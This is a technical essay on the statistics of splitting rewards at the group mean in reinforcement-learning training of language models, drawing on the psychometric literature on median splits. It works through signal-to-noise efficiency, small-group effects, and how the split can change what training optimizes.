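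Maxwell and Delaney (1993), in *Bivariate Median Splits and Spurious Statistical Significance*, showed that splitting two correlated predictors at their medians can produce spurious statistical significance. MacCallum and colleagues give an example with 100 cases. The first predictor has a correlation of 0.70 with the outcome, the second has a correlation of 0.35, and the correlation between the two predictors is 0.50. Since 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, the second predictor is related to the outcome only through the first. Regression, which estimates each predictor's contribution with the other held fixed, correctly gives coefficients of 0.70 and 0.00. After median splits on both predictors, the second has a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02).

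Vargha and colleagues' formulas give the size of the illusion in a large, normally distributed population with these correlations. The size is measured by the partial correlation, the correlation between the second predictor and the outcome after removing what the first predictor explains of each.

| Predictors split at the median | Partial correlation of the second predictor with the outcome |
|---|---|
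| Neither | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.17 |
| Only the second | 0 |

The false effect comes from splitting the first predictor, the one that affects the outcome. The split label captures only part of that predictor's influence, so the analysis attributes some of the rest to the second predictor. Splitting the second predictor as well makes it a weaker proxy for the first, so the false effect is smaller when both are split. A larger sample doesn't remove the error, because it is a bias, and makes the false effect more likely to reach statistical significance.

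Statisticians call the influence of a confounder that remains after adjustment residual confounding. In *Checking assumptions*, Cost, Unternaehrer and colleagues (2026) simulated health studies that record sex or gender as one of two categories when continuous traits, such as hormone levels, drive the outcome. Using the category instead of the continuous measure increased residual confounding by up to 80%.

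This argument applies only partly to training. A policy gradient does not fit a regression with several predictors, so it has no coefficient that could absorb another predictor's influence. When a reward has several components, such as accuracy and style, the developer chooses their weights in advance, so the algorithm doesn't estimate them.

The nearest case in training is a method that splits each component at its own group mean and then adds the labels. Suppose that four rollouts have these scores and that the total reward is the sum of the two components:

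| Rollout | Accuracy | Style | Centred advantage of the total | Sum of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.49 | +0.44 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.52 | +0.07 | +2 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.47 | −2 |

Rollout A is by far the best, but it has no effect on the update because its style score is 0.01 below average, and the resulting −1 cancels its +1 for accuracy. Rollout B, which is barely better than average overall, gets the strongest positive push. Style scores vary by only 0.04 across the group and accuracy scores by 0.90, but the two count equally once they are converted to labels. If A were also slightly below average on a third component, its labels would add up to −1, and training would push the model away from its best response. Splitting the total reward at its mean avoids this reversal because A and B get +1, and C and D get −1.

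As in Maxwell and Delaney's work, a nearly irrelevant quantity gains influence, but their effect requires correlated predictors. This one can occur even when the components are unrelated, because splitting gives every component the same weight however little it varies. Standardizing each component separately has some of the same effect. It would give B an advantage of 1.42 and A only 0.77, though A would still rank above C, at 0.48.

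### The case for splitting

The fullest recent defence of median splits comes from consumer psychology. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argue that the warnings had become too sweeping. They point out that Maxwell and Delaney's demonstration used a constructed data set of 16 cases in which one predictor correlated at 0.996 with the outcome, which is very unlike real behavioural data.

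They ran simulations with 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, drawing 10,000 samples for each. When the two predictors were uncorrelated, splitting the first did not change the average coefficient of the second. When the predictors had a correlation of 0.5, splitting the first raised the second's average coefficient from 0.199 to 0.242, an increase they consider very small. They conclude that a median split is legitimate in a common kind of experiment, where one predictor is a measured trait that the researcher splits and the other is a condition assigned at random. Random assignment keeps the two predictors uncorrelated, apart from chance.

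Kahan, Rushton and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates*, simulated randomized trials that adjusted for a patient characteristic such as body mass index. Splitting the characteristic in two did not bias the estimated treatment effect or raise the rate of false positives, but methods that kept it continuous typically had more power.

The increase of 0.043 is also an average over many combinations of correlations, and the increase for a particular combination can be larger. In MacCallum and colleagues' example, splitting only the first predictor raises the second's coefficient from 0 to about 0.15. The journal published two replies to the defence. McClelland and colleagues (2015), in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, dispute its conceptual arguments and report technical errors in its simulations. Rucker, McShane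 and Preacher (2015) recommend regression on the original scores even when the assumptions behind the defence hold.

For training with a single reward, the dispute over spurious effects matters less than the loss of information. Iacobucci and colleagues' own simulations confirm that loss. When the predictors were uncorrelated, splitting the first one in two reduced its average coefficient from 0.300 to 0.240, almost exactly Cohen's factor. They answer that researchers can recruit more people. A developer can likewise sample more rollouts, but the model has to generate each one and a grader has to score it. Offsetting Cohen's loss in full would take about 57% more rollouts.

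DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked researchers why they split their variables. Some said that splitting made analyses easier to run and explain, and others said that their theories were about types of people. DeCoster and colleagues then tested these justifications in simulations. *Differences between left- and right-handers in approach/avoidance motivation* (Hardie and Wright, 2014) reports that continuous scores did better in most cases but not all. DeCoster and colleagues also accepted extreme-group designs, in which a study recruits only people from the two ends of a scale.

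In their MPO experiments, Gupta and colleagues did something similar by dropping the middle one of every five responses. The benefit is smaller in training, though. A psychologist who recruits only extreme scorers doesn't have to run the full study on everyone else. A training algorithm has to generate and score every response before the middle ones can be identified, so dropping them saves only the computation needed to include them in the update.

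In Hardie and Wright's own data, one result depended on where the cut was made. They gave 689 people a handedness questionnaire scored from −100 to 100 and tried six cut-offs for calling someone a "consistent" hander. With a cut-off of 85 in either direction, consistent handers scored higher than inconsistent ones on a scale of fear and withdrawal (p = 0.001). With the other five, the two groups did not differ significantly on that scale. When rewards are binarized at the group mean, the cut-off moves from one set of rollouts to the next.

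Critics of splitting accept it when the scores reflect real categories. Cohen notes that a split can raise a correlation if the underlying relationship is a step, with one level of outcome below a critical score and another above it. MacCallum and colleagues give the example of cigarettes smoked per day, where a large cluster of zeros separates non-smokers from smokers. They insist that researchers first show that the categories exist, and warn that a median split is unlikely to fall on the boundary between them.

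A reward can have this structure too. A reward model that scores mathematics answers on a continuous scale may only be estimating whether an answer is right or wrong. If so, the differences among its scores for correct answers may be meaningless, and a split could remove them without losing useful information. This assumes that the split falls between the two clusters of scores, which splitting at the group mean does not guarantee.

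### A scale that is reliable at one end

The most direct challenge to the critique comes from psychiatry, where researchers use the Alda score, a 0-to-10 rating of how well a patient with bipolar disorder has responded to lithium. Many studies count a score of 7 or more as a response and lower scores as non-response. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, asked whether this split loses information. They compared ratings of 12 written case descriptions by 59 raters at sites around the world with scores agreed by consensus at one site.

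The raters tended to agree more about good responders. Average ratings at each site ranged from 7.2 to 9.1 for one case with a consensus score of 9, and from 1 to 7.5 for one with a consensus score of 5. But another case with a consensus score of 9 averaged only 5 at one site. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the structure of the scale may explain the greater agreement, since only 79 combinations of item scores produce a total of 7 or more, while 2,159 produce a total of 3 or less.

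They then measured mutual information, which is how much an observed rating reduces uncertainty about the consensus score. The two-way label carried more information than the full scale only after they added substantial random disagreement, equivalent to about 3.5 imaginary ratings at each of the eleven possible scores. They justify adding it by arguing that their raters were specialists and that ordinary clinicians would probably disagree more.

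Nunes and colleagues based their finding about statistical power on simulated sets of 750 cases, using a scale that was reliable at its low end and increasingly noisy toward the top, the reverse of the Alda score. A cut at 3, near the reliable end, gave more power than either a cut at 5 or a correlation computed from the full scores. When the scale was equally reliable throughout, the full scores gave more power, as Cohen would predict. The printed formula for the power of the correlation test omits the sample size, which would make the full scores look far weaker than they are. The simulation code probably included it, since the full scores could hardly have given more power in the second comparison otherwise.

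These results show that a split can work better than an ordinary analysis of the full scores when most of the scale is noise, but not that it works better than every graded analysis. The correlation in the simulation weighted the noisy part of the scale as heavily as the reliable part. A method that shrank differences in the noisy part and kept those in the reliable part might do better than both the split and the correlation.

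Some rewards probably have the same asymmetry. Graders may agree on which medical answers are excellent but disagree about how to rank the mediocre ones. Similarly, a program that passes every test may be a clear success, while the number of tests a failed program passes may be a poor measure of how close it came. In such cases, Nunes and colleagues' findings support using a fixed threshold at the edge of the reliable range. If all the responses to a medical question are mediocre, a mean split divides them within the range where graders disagree.

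## How much training signal the split discards

Cohen's factor of 0.798 describes what a split does to a correlation. Applying it to training requires a measure of how much an update reflects the rewards rather than sampling chance. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected update divided by the update's standard deviation over repeated samples of rollouts. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines the ratio this way for a single parameter. It treats the ratio as a proxy for training efficiency because Roberts and Tedrake (2008) found in experiments that the ratio tracked how well a policy learned from a fixed number of evaluations.

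### From a correlation to a signal-to-noise ratio

The following derivation is an original application of a standard statistical result, not a finding from a paper on language model training. Take one prompt and one direction in which the parameters could move. For each rollout, let r be the reward and s the part of the log-probability gradient that lies along that direction. A training method multiplies s by a weight f(r) and averages over the group:

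$$\hat u = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} f(r_i)\, s_i$$

With μ as the expected reward, f(r) is r − μ for a centred advantage and the sign of r − μ for a mean split. Suppose that s depends on the reward weakly and linearly:

$$s = \beta\,(r-\mu) + e$$

Here e, with variance σ_e², is the part of s unrelated to the reward. It makes up most of s because a rollout's gradient adds up contributions from thousands of tokens, and most of these are unrelated to the reward (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let Gains FADE*).

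The signal from one rollout is the average of f(r) times s, which equals β Cov(f(r), r). If the weights average zero and β is small, the variance is close to σ_e² Var(f(r)). Dividing the squared signal by the variance gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f(r),r)^2}{\sigma_e^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f(r))} = \frac{\beta^2\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_e^2}\;\mathrm{corr}(f(r),r)^2$$

where σ_r² is the variance of the rewards. The fraction on the right is the same for every choice of weights. For a centred advantage the correlation is 1, so the squared correlation is the efficiency of any other scheme.

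Averaging G independent rollouts divides the variance by G, so the squared ratio grows in proportion to G. A scheme with half the efficiency therefore needs twice as many rollouts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves an upper bound on the ratio that also grows as the square root of G. For normally distributed rewards, the mean split's correlation is Cohen's 0.798 and its efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.64, so it needs about 1.57 times as many rollouts as graded advantages do. Splitting a group of 16 gives roughly the precision of 10 rollouts with graded advantages.

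The standard result comes from Lagakos (1988), *Effects of mismodelling and mismeasuring explanatory variables on tests of their association*. For three common statistical tests, replacing the correct version of a variable with a distorted one reduces efficiency to the squared correlation between the two. Cutting a continuous variable into categories is one of the distortions covered.

An analysis of pass/fail rewards gives an independent check on the first part of the formula. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also split each rollout's gradient into a reward-dependent part and a remainder. For GRPO with a pass rate of p, they found that the squared ratio is proportional to the number of rollouts and, in large groups, to p(1 − p), which is the variance of a pass/fail reward, as the formula requires. They also measured the ratio while training Qwen3-1.7B,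 a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. It was much lower under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning throughout training, which fits the assumption that e dominates.

### The effect of a small group

The derivation cuts at the true expected reward, whereas a real mean split uses the average of a few rollouts. For normal rewards this makes no difference to the comparison with centred advantages: the efficiency is exactly 2/π at every group size. The comparison with GRPO's standardized advantages does depend on the group size. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that it estimates from the same few rollouts, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that scaling the gradient by such a noisy number adds variance. The same calculation gives the size of the effect for prompts whose rewards have the same true spread:

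| Group size | Standardized relative to centred | Mean split relative to centred | Mean split relative to standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a group of two rollouts, standardized advantages are the same as mean-split labels, so both lose 36% of the training signal. With eight or more rollouts, standardization loses little, while the split still loses nearly the full 36%.

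### How the shape of the rewards changes the loss

A strict fixed threshold could easily leave only one rollout in eight above the cut. If rewards are normally distributed, that cut is 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. Cohen's formula then gives a correlation of 0.62 and an efficiency of 0.39, so the method needs about 2.6 times as many rollouts. This efficiency assumes that the algorithm centres the labels. Raw labels of +1 and −1 would average −0.75, and this constant would add noise but no signal, lowering the efficiency to 0.17.

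Splitting the group of eight at its mean discards about as much signal, even though half the rollouts fall on each side. If those eight values are the whole distribution, the correlation of 0.63 gives an efficiency of 0.40. The best and worst rollouts account for 96% of the summed squared deviations from the mean.

Suppose that the rewards form two equally common clusters, centred at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The labels identify the cluster almost perfectly and lose only the small differences within it. The correlation between labels and rewards is 0.98 and the efficiency is 0.96, so 4% more rollouts would make up for the loss.

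Gelman and Park's *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* calculates efficiencies for several other distributions in a linear regression on one predictor. It also examines a three-way split that labels the top and bottom of the distribution and drops the middle. The table gives the paper's figures for the uniform, normal, and long-tailed Laplace and t distributions. The other rows come from the formula above.

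| Distribution of rewards | Two-way split | Three-way split | Share kept at each end in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight clusters | 0.96 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.89 | 33% |
| Normal | 0.63 | 0.81 | 27% |
| t with 4 degrees of freedom | 0.52 | 0.69 | 21% |
| Laplace | 0.49 | 0.74 | 18% |
| Group of eight | 0.40 | 0.64 | 25% |

Gelman and Park's figures come from simulated draws, and the exact value for a two-way split is 0.50 for both long-tailed distributions. The longer the tails, the more of the signal comes from a few exceptional rollouts and the more a two-way split loses. Dropping the middle rollouts recovers about half the loss for most of these distributions, but it increases the loss when the rewards form two clusters, because it discards rollouts that were already labeled correctly.

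Gupta and colleagues' rule of keeping the two best and two worst of five responses is a small version of the three-way split. With normal rewards and equal weights, its efficiency is 0.69, slightly better than the mean split's 0.64. Ranked advantages do better still, with an efficiency of 3/π, or about 0.95, in large groups with normal rewards. Most of what the mean split loses there is therefore the order of the rollouts on each side rather than the exact reward gaps. In the group of eight, where the sizes of the gaps matter more, ranking has an efficiency of 0.75.

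Gelman (2015), in *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, reports that McClelland, a critic of median splits, thinks three-way splits are a mistake too. A regression on the full scores can estimate the difference between the high and low groups without bias, so a researcher who wants that comparison doesn't need to discard anything.

### When the premises fail

The figure of 0.64 also depends on the link between rewards and gradients. Statisticians define relative efficiency for weak effects: the formal definition in *Adjusting for non-confounding covariates in case-control association studies* (2022) lets the effect shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In the policy gradient, a strong relation favours the split. If r and s are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the exact efficiency is

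$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\rho^2}$$

This is 0.65 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.74 at 0.3, and it passes 1 at about 0.53. When the correlation is strong, an extreme reward tends to come with an extreme s, and a graded advantage multiplies the two. A few rollouts then add a lot of variance to the update, and weighting the rollouts equally limits their influence.

Correlations that high seem unlikely along most directions in a language model, particularly for agents that act over many turns. Pernot and Retault call a turn routine if the choice made there doesn't affect the distribution of the final reward. They prove that when a weight is computed only from the group's final rewards, routine turns add noise but no expected signal. Mean-split labels and standardized advantages are both weights of this kind. This noise weakens the correlation, which brings the efficiency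 closer to 0.64.

In the same analysis, assigning credit turn by turn with a perfect critic improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to one over the square root of the share of turns that matter. Results from an environment built to test this relationship matched it closely over a fifty-fold range. If one turn in fifty matters, the ratio improves roughly sevenfold, which is equivalent to using roughly 50 times as many rollouts. For such an agent, giving every turn the same advantage can lose far more signal than splitting the rewards at the group mean.

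If the relation is curved, the best weight for each reward is the average value of s at that reward, not the reward itself. If this average is flat on both sides of the mean reward and jumps at the mean, the labels are the best possible weights. With normally distributed rewards, the graded advantages are then only 64% as efficient as the labels. This is Cohen's exception for step-shaped relations, applied to training.

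The derivation also assumes that the variance of e is the same at every reward. Decugis and colleagues doubt this for reasoning models, since failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. If the variance of e rose steadily as rewards fell, the figure would still be 0.64 for normal rewards, because the extra noise below the mean would offset the reduced noise above it. Noise that rises toward both extremes would hurt graded advantages more than the mean split, because graded advantages put most of their weight there. The mean split would match graded advantages if the variance of e were about 40% higher one standard deviation from the mean than at the mean, and 160% higher at two.

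The split can also lose more signal when rollouts branch from a shared opening, because they all contain the same gradient from that opening. Graded advantages cancel this shared gradient because they add up to zero within a group, but the labels do so only when the two sets are equal in size. If six of eight rollouts fall on one side, the labels add up to 4 or −4, and the shared gradient stays in the update as noise. The split's relative loss is smaller when variation between prompts dominates, because that variation affects both methods and more rollouts per prompt cannot reduce it.

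Finally, the formula doesn't account for errors in the rewards. Cohen showed that the loss from splitting adds to the loss from measurement error, so normally distributed scoring errors would leave the ratio between the two methods at 0.64. Coarse values can work better under other kinds of error, and *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) rounds a learning signal to a few levels to protect against such errors.

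### A published comparison of coarse and fine rewards

*SSL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares signal-to-noise ratios for coarse and fine rewards. Its coarse reward is binary and depends on whether the agent completed its task, which is a fixed criterion rather than a split at the group mean. Its fine reward adds a tiered bonus based on how close the attempt came to an ideal solution. The paper states that the tiered reward's ratio along the direction of the pass/fail gradient is at least as high as the pass/fail reward's, provided that the closeness score has non-negative covariance with the gradient in that direction.

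That condition is too weak. A purely random closeness score would have zero covariance and so would meet it. Adding such a score to the reward would leave the expected update unchanged but increase its variance, so the ratio would fall. Finer rewards help only if they carry information about the gradient beyond what the pass/fail result provides, and enough of it to outweigh the variance they add. Wu, Yang and colleagues warn that raw continuous scores often contain irrelevant variation, which is why they round them into tiers. Likewise, the differences that a mean split discards are lost signal only to the extent that they are related to the gradient.

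*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO, RLOO and its own method, MaxRL, at different numbers of rollouts by dividing the total variance of the gradient by the squared length of the average gradient. Running the same test on one set of continuous rewards, with and without a mean split, would show how large the loss is in practice and how close the efficiency comes to 0.64.

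### Whether the optimizer can make up the loss

Modern optimizers rescale the update, so the overall scale of the advantages has little effect on step size. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying every advantage by ten therefore leaves its steps almost unchanged, and labels of ±1 don't produce larger steps than centred advantages of around 0.2.

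But this division scales the signal and the noise by the same factor. When noise dominates, Adam's divisor is roughly the size of the noise, so a parameter's average step is roughly proportional to its signal-to-noise ratio. With normally distributed rewards, splitting at the mean reduces the average step to 0.80 of its size under graded rewards, while the random movement stays the same. Raising the learning rate by 25% would restore the average step but also make the random movement 25% larger.

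*h1* (2025) gives a bound that shows what the best choice of step length can achieve. For an update in the direction of the true gradient on average, the guaranteed improvement in expected reward is

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+1/S}$$

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change and S is the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the whole update. Since this is already the result for the best step length, no further rescaling can improve it.

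Under the bound, the split loses a larger share of the guaranteed improvement when S is smaller. A mean split with an efficiency of 0.64 keeps 66% of that improvement if S is 0.1 with graded advantages, 78% if S is 1, and 95% if S is 10. A developer who averages over very large batches therefore loses little progress per update by splitting, though a graded method could have reached the same precision with a smaller batch.

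Some optimizers change the direction of the step as well as its length. Muon, which developers use mainly in pretraining, treats the update to each weight matrix as a combination of directions and gives them all nearly equal strength. Fan and colleagues found that this makes noisy directions about as strong as informative ones. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, accuracy on a mathematics test rose steadily under AdamW, a variant of Adam, and fell to almost zero under Muon.

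Their alternative, Pion, keeps the strongest directions and suppresses the weak ones, and it outperformed AdamW in the same kind of training. This filter can raise the signal-to-noise ratio if the signal lies mostly in the strong directions. But it acts on the combined gradient, after the algorithm has replaced rewards with labels, so it cannot recover the difference between a rollout that scored 0.55 and one that scored 0.90 if both were labelled +1. A developer could apply the same filter to a graded update, which would have less noise to remove.

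## How the split changes what training aims for

Splitting rewards at the mean produces the same update with more noise only if the binary labels push the policy, on average, in the same direction as graded advantages. In that case, more rollouts would compensate for the efficiency of 0.64. If the labels push toward different responses, a larger group reduces the noise but leaves the update pointing in the wrong direction.

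### Frequent small wins and rare large ones

In a large group, the group mean is close to the model's expected reward μ on the prompt. Consider one kind of response, with a reward that varies from rollout to rollout. If no reward falls exactly on the mean, the average mean-split label for that kind of response is

$$P(r>\mu) - P(r<\mu) = 2\,P(r>\mu) - 1$$

For a given kind of response, the average centred advantage is its expected reward minus the group mean μ. The average label instead depends on how often that kind of response scores above μ.

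Suppose a model can approach a prompt in two ways. Type A earns 1 with probability 0.4, type B earns 10 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise earn nothing. B has the higher expected reward, 1.0 against 0.4. If the model uses each type half the time, the mean reward is 0.7. The centred advantages average −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B, so training shifts the model toward B. The binary labels average −0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Both are negative, but training pushes B down harder, so the model shifts toward A.

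With a mean split, the shift continues until the model uses only A, because the mean always lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and A's successes stay above it. Expected reward falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Training with centred advantages instead raises it from 0.7 to 1.0.

The reversal can happen only if the rewards for types A and B are distributed differently around their averages. If the two distributions had the same shape and spread, the type with the higher average would also beat the group mean more often.

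Standardizing the advantages does not change the direction in a large group, because all prompts with the same reward distribution have nearly the same divisor. In a small group, the divisor depends heavily on whether the group includes a 10. A single reward of 10 among seven zeros gets a standardized advantage of 2.65, the same as a single reward of 1 among seven zeros. The table gives the average advantages when the model uses the two types equally often.

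| Advantage | Group size | Type A | Type B | Favoured type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Large | −0.30 | +0.30 | B |
| Standardized | 64 | −0.10 | +0.10 | B |
| Standardized | 16 | +0.08 | −0.08 | A |
| Standardized | 8 | +0.17 | −0.17 | A |
| Mean split | 8 | −0.36 | −0.68 | A |
| Mean split | Large | −0.20 | −0.80 | A |

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived GRPO's objective for the smallest and largest groups. With groups of two, the reward part of the objective depends only on how often a response wins a pairwise comparison. As groups grow, it approaches the gain in expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation. A GRPO run with eight rollouts per prompt may therefore already be somewhat biased toward responses that win often, and splitting rewards at the group mean keeps that bias at every group size.

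### A target that moves with the model

A fixed threshold turns each reward into a pass or a fail. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with pass/fail rewards, several common methods each raise some increasing function of the probability of passing. The function is the probability itself for plain REINFORCE, close to its logarithm for methods that train only on correct answers, and close to the arcsine of its square root for GRPO. On a single prompt, all of these functions are highest when the model passes every time, but they weight easy and hard prompts differently.

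Training on a mean split raises the probability of beating the current mean, which changes after every update. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) checked whether updates like this can be the gradient of any fixed objective, using GRPO with groups of two responses and three possible reward values. In groups of two, standardized advantages equal mean-split labels, so the result also applies to the split.

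The check relies on a symmetry that every gradient has. Adding probability to the middle reward must change the push toward the lowest reward by the same amount that adding probability to the lowest changes the push toward the middle. Here, with pushes measured relative to the highest reward, the first change is −1 and the second is +1, so no fixed objective can produce these updates. For GRPO, the mismatch shrinks as the group grows, but Patel and colleagues found that it does not disappear.

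Splitting rewards at the group mean can make training go in circles. For example, three types of response might each have three equally likely rewards: 2, 4 and 9 for the first, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. All three average 5, so centred advantages favour none of them. But in pairwise comparisons, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. With groups of two, a model that mostly uses the second type will drift toward the first, then the third, then back to the second.

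### Expected reward as a sum over thresholds

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, build their method, TailRL, on an identity that also shows how little of the expected reward a split retains. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$E[r] = \int_0^1 P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

A rollout that scores 0.62 exceeds every threshold from 0 up to 0.62, a stretch of length 0.62. Averaging these lengths over all rollouts gives the identity. In the group of eight, all rollouts exceed the thresholds below 0.05, seven exceed those between 0.05 and 0.48, and only the best exceeds those between 0.62 and 0.90. Multiplying the length of each stretch by the share of rollouts that exceed its thresholds, and adding the results, gives the group mean of 0.525.

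Training on expected reward raises the probability of exceeding every threshold, with equal weight on each. Splitting rewards at the group mean keeps only the threshold at that mean.

TailRL keeps all the thresholds but maximizes the average logarithm of the probabilities:

$$J = \int_0^1 \log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

The logarithm weights each threshold by one over the probability of exceeding it, so thresholds that the model rarely exceeds count most. In practice, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it, then subtracts the group's average credit. In the group of eight, the best rollout gets an advantage of +0.28, the rollout with reward 0.62 gets almost zero, and the other six get between −0.02 and −0.11. Like a mean split, TailRL therefore departs from maximizing expected reward, but it favors rare large wins rather than frequent small ones.

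Patel and colleagues apply the same decomposition to whole-number scores. Their method, ODRPO, turns a score from 1 to 10 into a series of pass/fail questions (is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on), computes a separate advantage for each question and adds them up. Every question has a fixed threshold, so by Davis and Recht's result each has a fixed objective, and so does the sum. Enough binary labels can therefore preserve a graded scale. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the extra normalization in their experiments removes the guarantee of a fixed objective.

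### Object localization with binarized scores

Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured what is lost by keeping a single threshold in an image task. A neural network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The reward is the area shared by this box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for one that misses entirely.

They binarized this reward at two thresholds, counting a box as a success if its overlap exceeded 0.5 in one version and 0.75 in the other. They trained a network on each binary reward with MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success probability. They compared both with networks trained with TailRL on the full overlap scores, using 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 rollouts per image and keeping all other settings the same. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which the network's preferred box exceeded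 each overlap level.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap score (TailRL) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Binarized at 0.75 (MaxRL) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Binarized at 0.5 (MaxRL) | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Each binarized version did as well as the full score up to its own threshold and much worse above it. On the stricter tests, TailRL kept improving as the number of rollouts grew, while the binarized versions levelled off. The loss was therefore not just one of efficiency, which more rollouts would have reduced.

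*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a pass/fail reward, every policy that always passes has the same expected reward, however it distributes probability among the passing outputs. For example, if the passing threshold is an overlap of 0.5, a network that always produces bounding boxes with an overlap of 0.51 gets no more reward for increasing the overlap.

This is good evidence that a fixed threshold limits quality above it, but weaker evidence about mean splits in GRPO, because both thresholds stayed the same throughout training. In addition, the graded method was TailRL, which gives extra weight to rare high scores, rather than GRPO or another method that uses centred or standardized advantages. TailRL is identical to MaxRL when rewards are pass/fail, so the comparison isolates the effect of binarizing only within that family of objectives.

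The choice of objective mattered a great deal in the paper's main localization experiment. GRPO and RLOO trained on full overlap scores with 1,024 rollouts per image, but both did worse than TailRL with 16. MaxRL, which combines a binary reward with a logarithmic objective, roughly matched TailRL on the easiest test, so it seems to have beaten GRPO and RLOO there, even though they used the full reward with the usual objective.

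### Whether a rising mean avoids the plateau

When rewards are split at the group mean, the threshold for a positive reward rises as the policy improves. When the average overlap is 0.5, a box with an overlap of 0.6 gets +1. Once the average reaches 0.7, the same box gets −1, and only boxes with an overlap above 0.7 gain probability.

Under one strong assumption, the improvement never stalls. Suppose that training could change the log-probability of every response separately, in proportion to its label. For small steps, the expected reward would then rise at a rate of

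$$E\big[(r-\mu)\,\mathrm{sign}(r-\mu)\big] = E\,|r-\mu|$$

This is positive as long as any two possible responses earn different rewards, so training would continue until only the best responses remained.

The example with types A and B violates the assumption, because the model can choose a type but not whether an attempt succeeds. If it could single out the successful attempts, those with rewards of 1 and 10 would both become more likely at first. If both grew in proportion, the mean would pass 1 when failures had fallen from 75% of rollouts to about 64%. From then on, attempts with a reward of 1 would get −1, and only those with a reward of 10 would become more likely. A real language model is somewhere in between. It can learn which of its responses succeed, but all responses share the same parameters, so raising the probability of one also affects others that resemble it. If the expected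 reward falls as a result, the threshold falls with it.

Akimoto and Ollivier (2012) prove two guarantees for other optimization methods in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, but neither covers a split at the group mean. The first applies to algorithms that repeatedly sample candidates, select a fixed top fraction and shift toward it. The score at this moving cut-off improves with every step, provided that the steps are not too large and the number of samples is unlimited. Selecting the top half would thus improve the median, but a mean split does not select a fixed fraction. The second guarantee is for the expected score and requires weights proportional to the scores, which a mean split does not use.

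A moving threshold also makes progress harder to see. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) points out that weights based on a candidate's rank within the current distribution have the same average for every distribution. The labels from a median split, for example, average zero however good the model becomes. The average of mean-split labels can differ from zero, but it reflects only the share of rollouts above the mean, so a developer has to track the original rewards to see progress.

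Graded rewards do not always prevent a plateau either. In an experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a language model rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. The reward was the program's speed relative to the original if it was correct and 0 if it was incorrect, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of rollouts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With 16 rollouts per program, GRPO and RLOO both learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward settled just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. Small-group standardization cannot fully explain the plateau, because RLOO does not standardize.

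It is unclear how a mean split would have done on this task. As long as most rollouts fail, the mean is usually below 1, so a copy gets the same label as a much faster program. Once the model copies almost every time, a single program that runs three times as fast raises the mean of a group of 16 to 1.125. All 15 copies then fall below the mean, and the split penalizes them. But by then the model may hardly ever write a faster program.

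### When the changed aim is the right one

Sometimes all that matters is whether an answer meets a standard. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a user may have no use for a nearly correct program. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls binary correctness a natural reward where exact checking is possible, and notes that the model cannot directly manipulate it. A developer might also prefer type A to type B because A succeeds four times as often, or because a score of 10 is more likely to be a grading error than a real success.

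A fixed threshold represents a known standard better than the group mean does. When every response in a group meets the standard, a mean split still pushes the model away from those below the mean, whereas a fixed threshold does not.

*SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to adjust analog circuits, combines a pass/fail threshold with a graded reward. A design that meets its specification earns at least 1, with a bonus of up to 0.5 that depends on the margin. A design that falls short always earns less than 1. This reward puts meeting the specification first but still rewards improvements to a design that already meets it.

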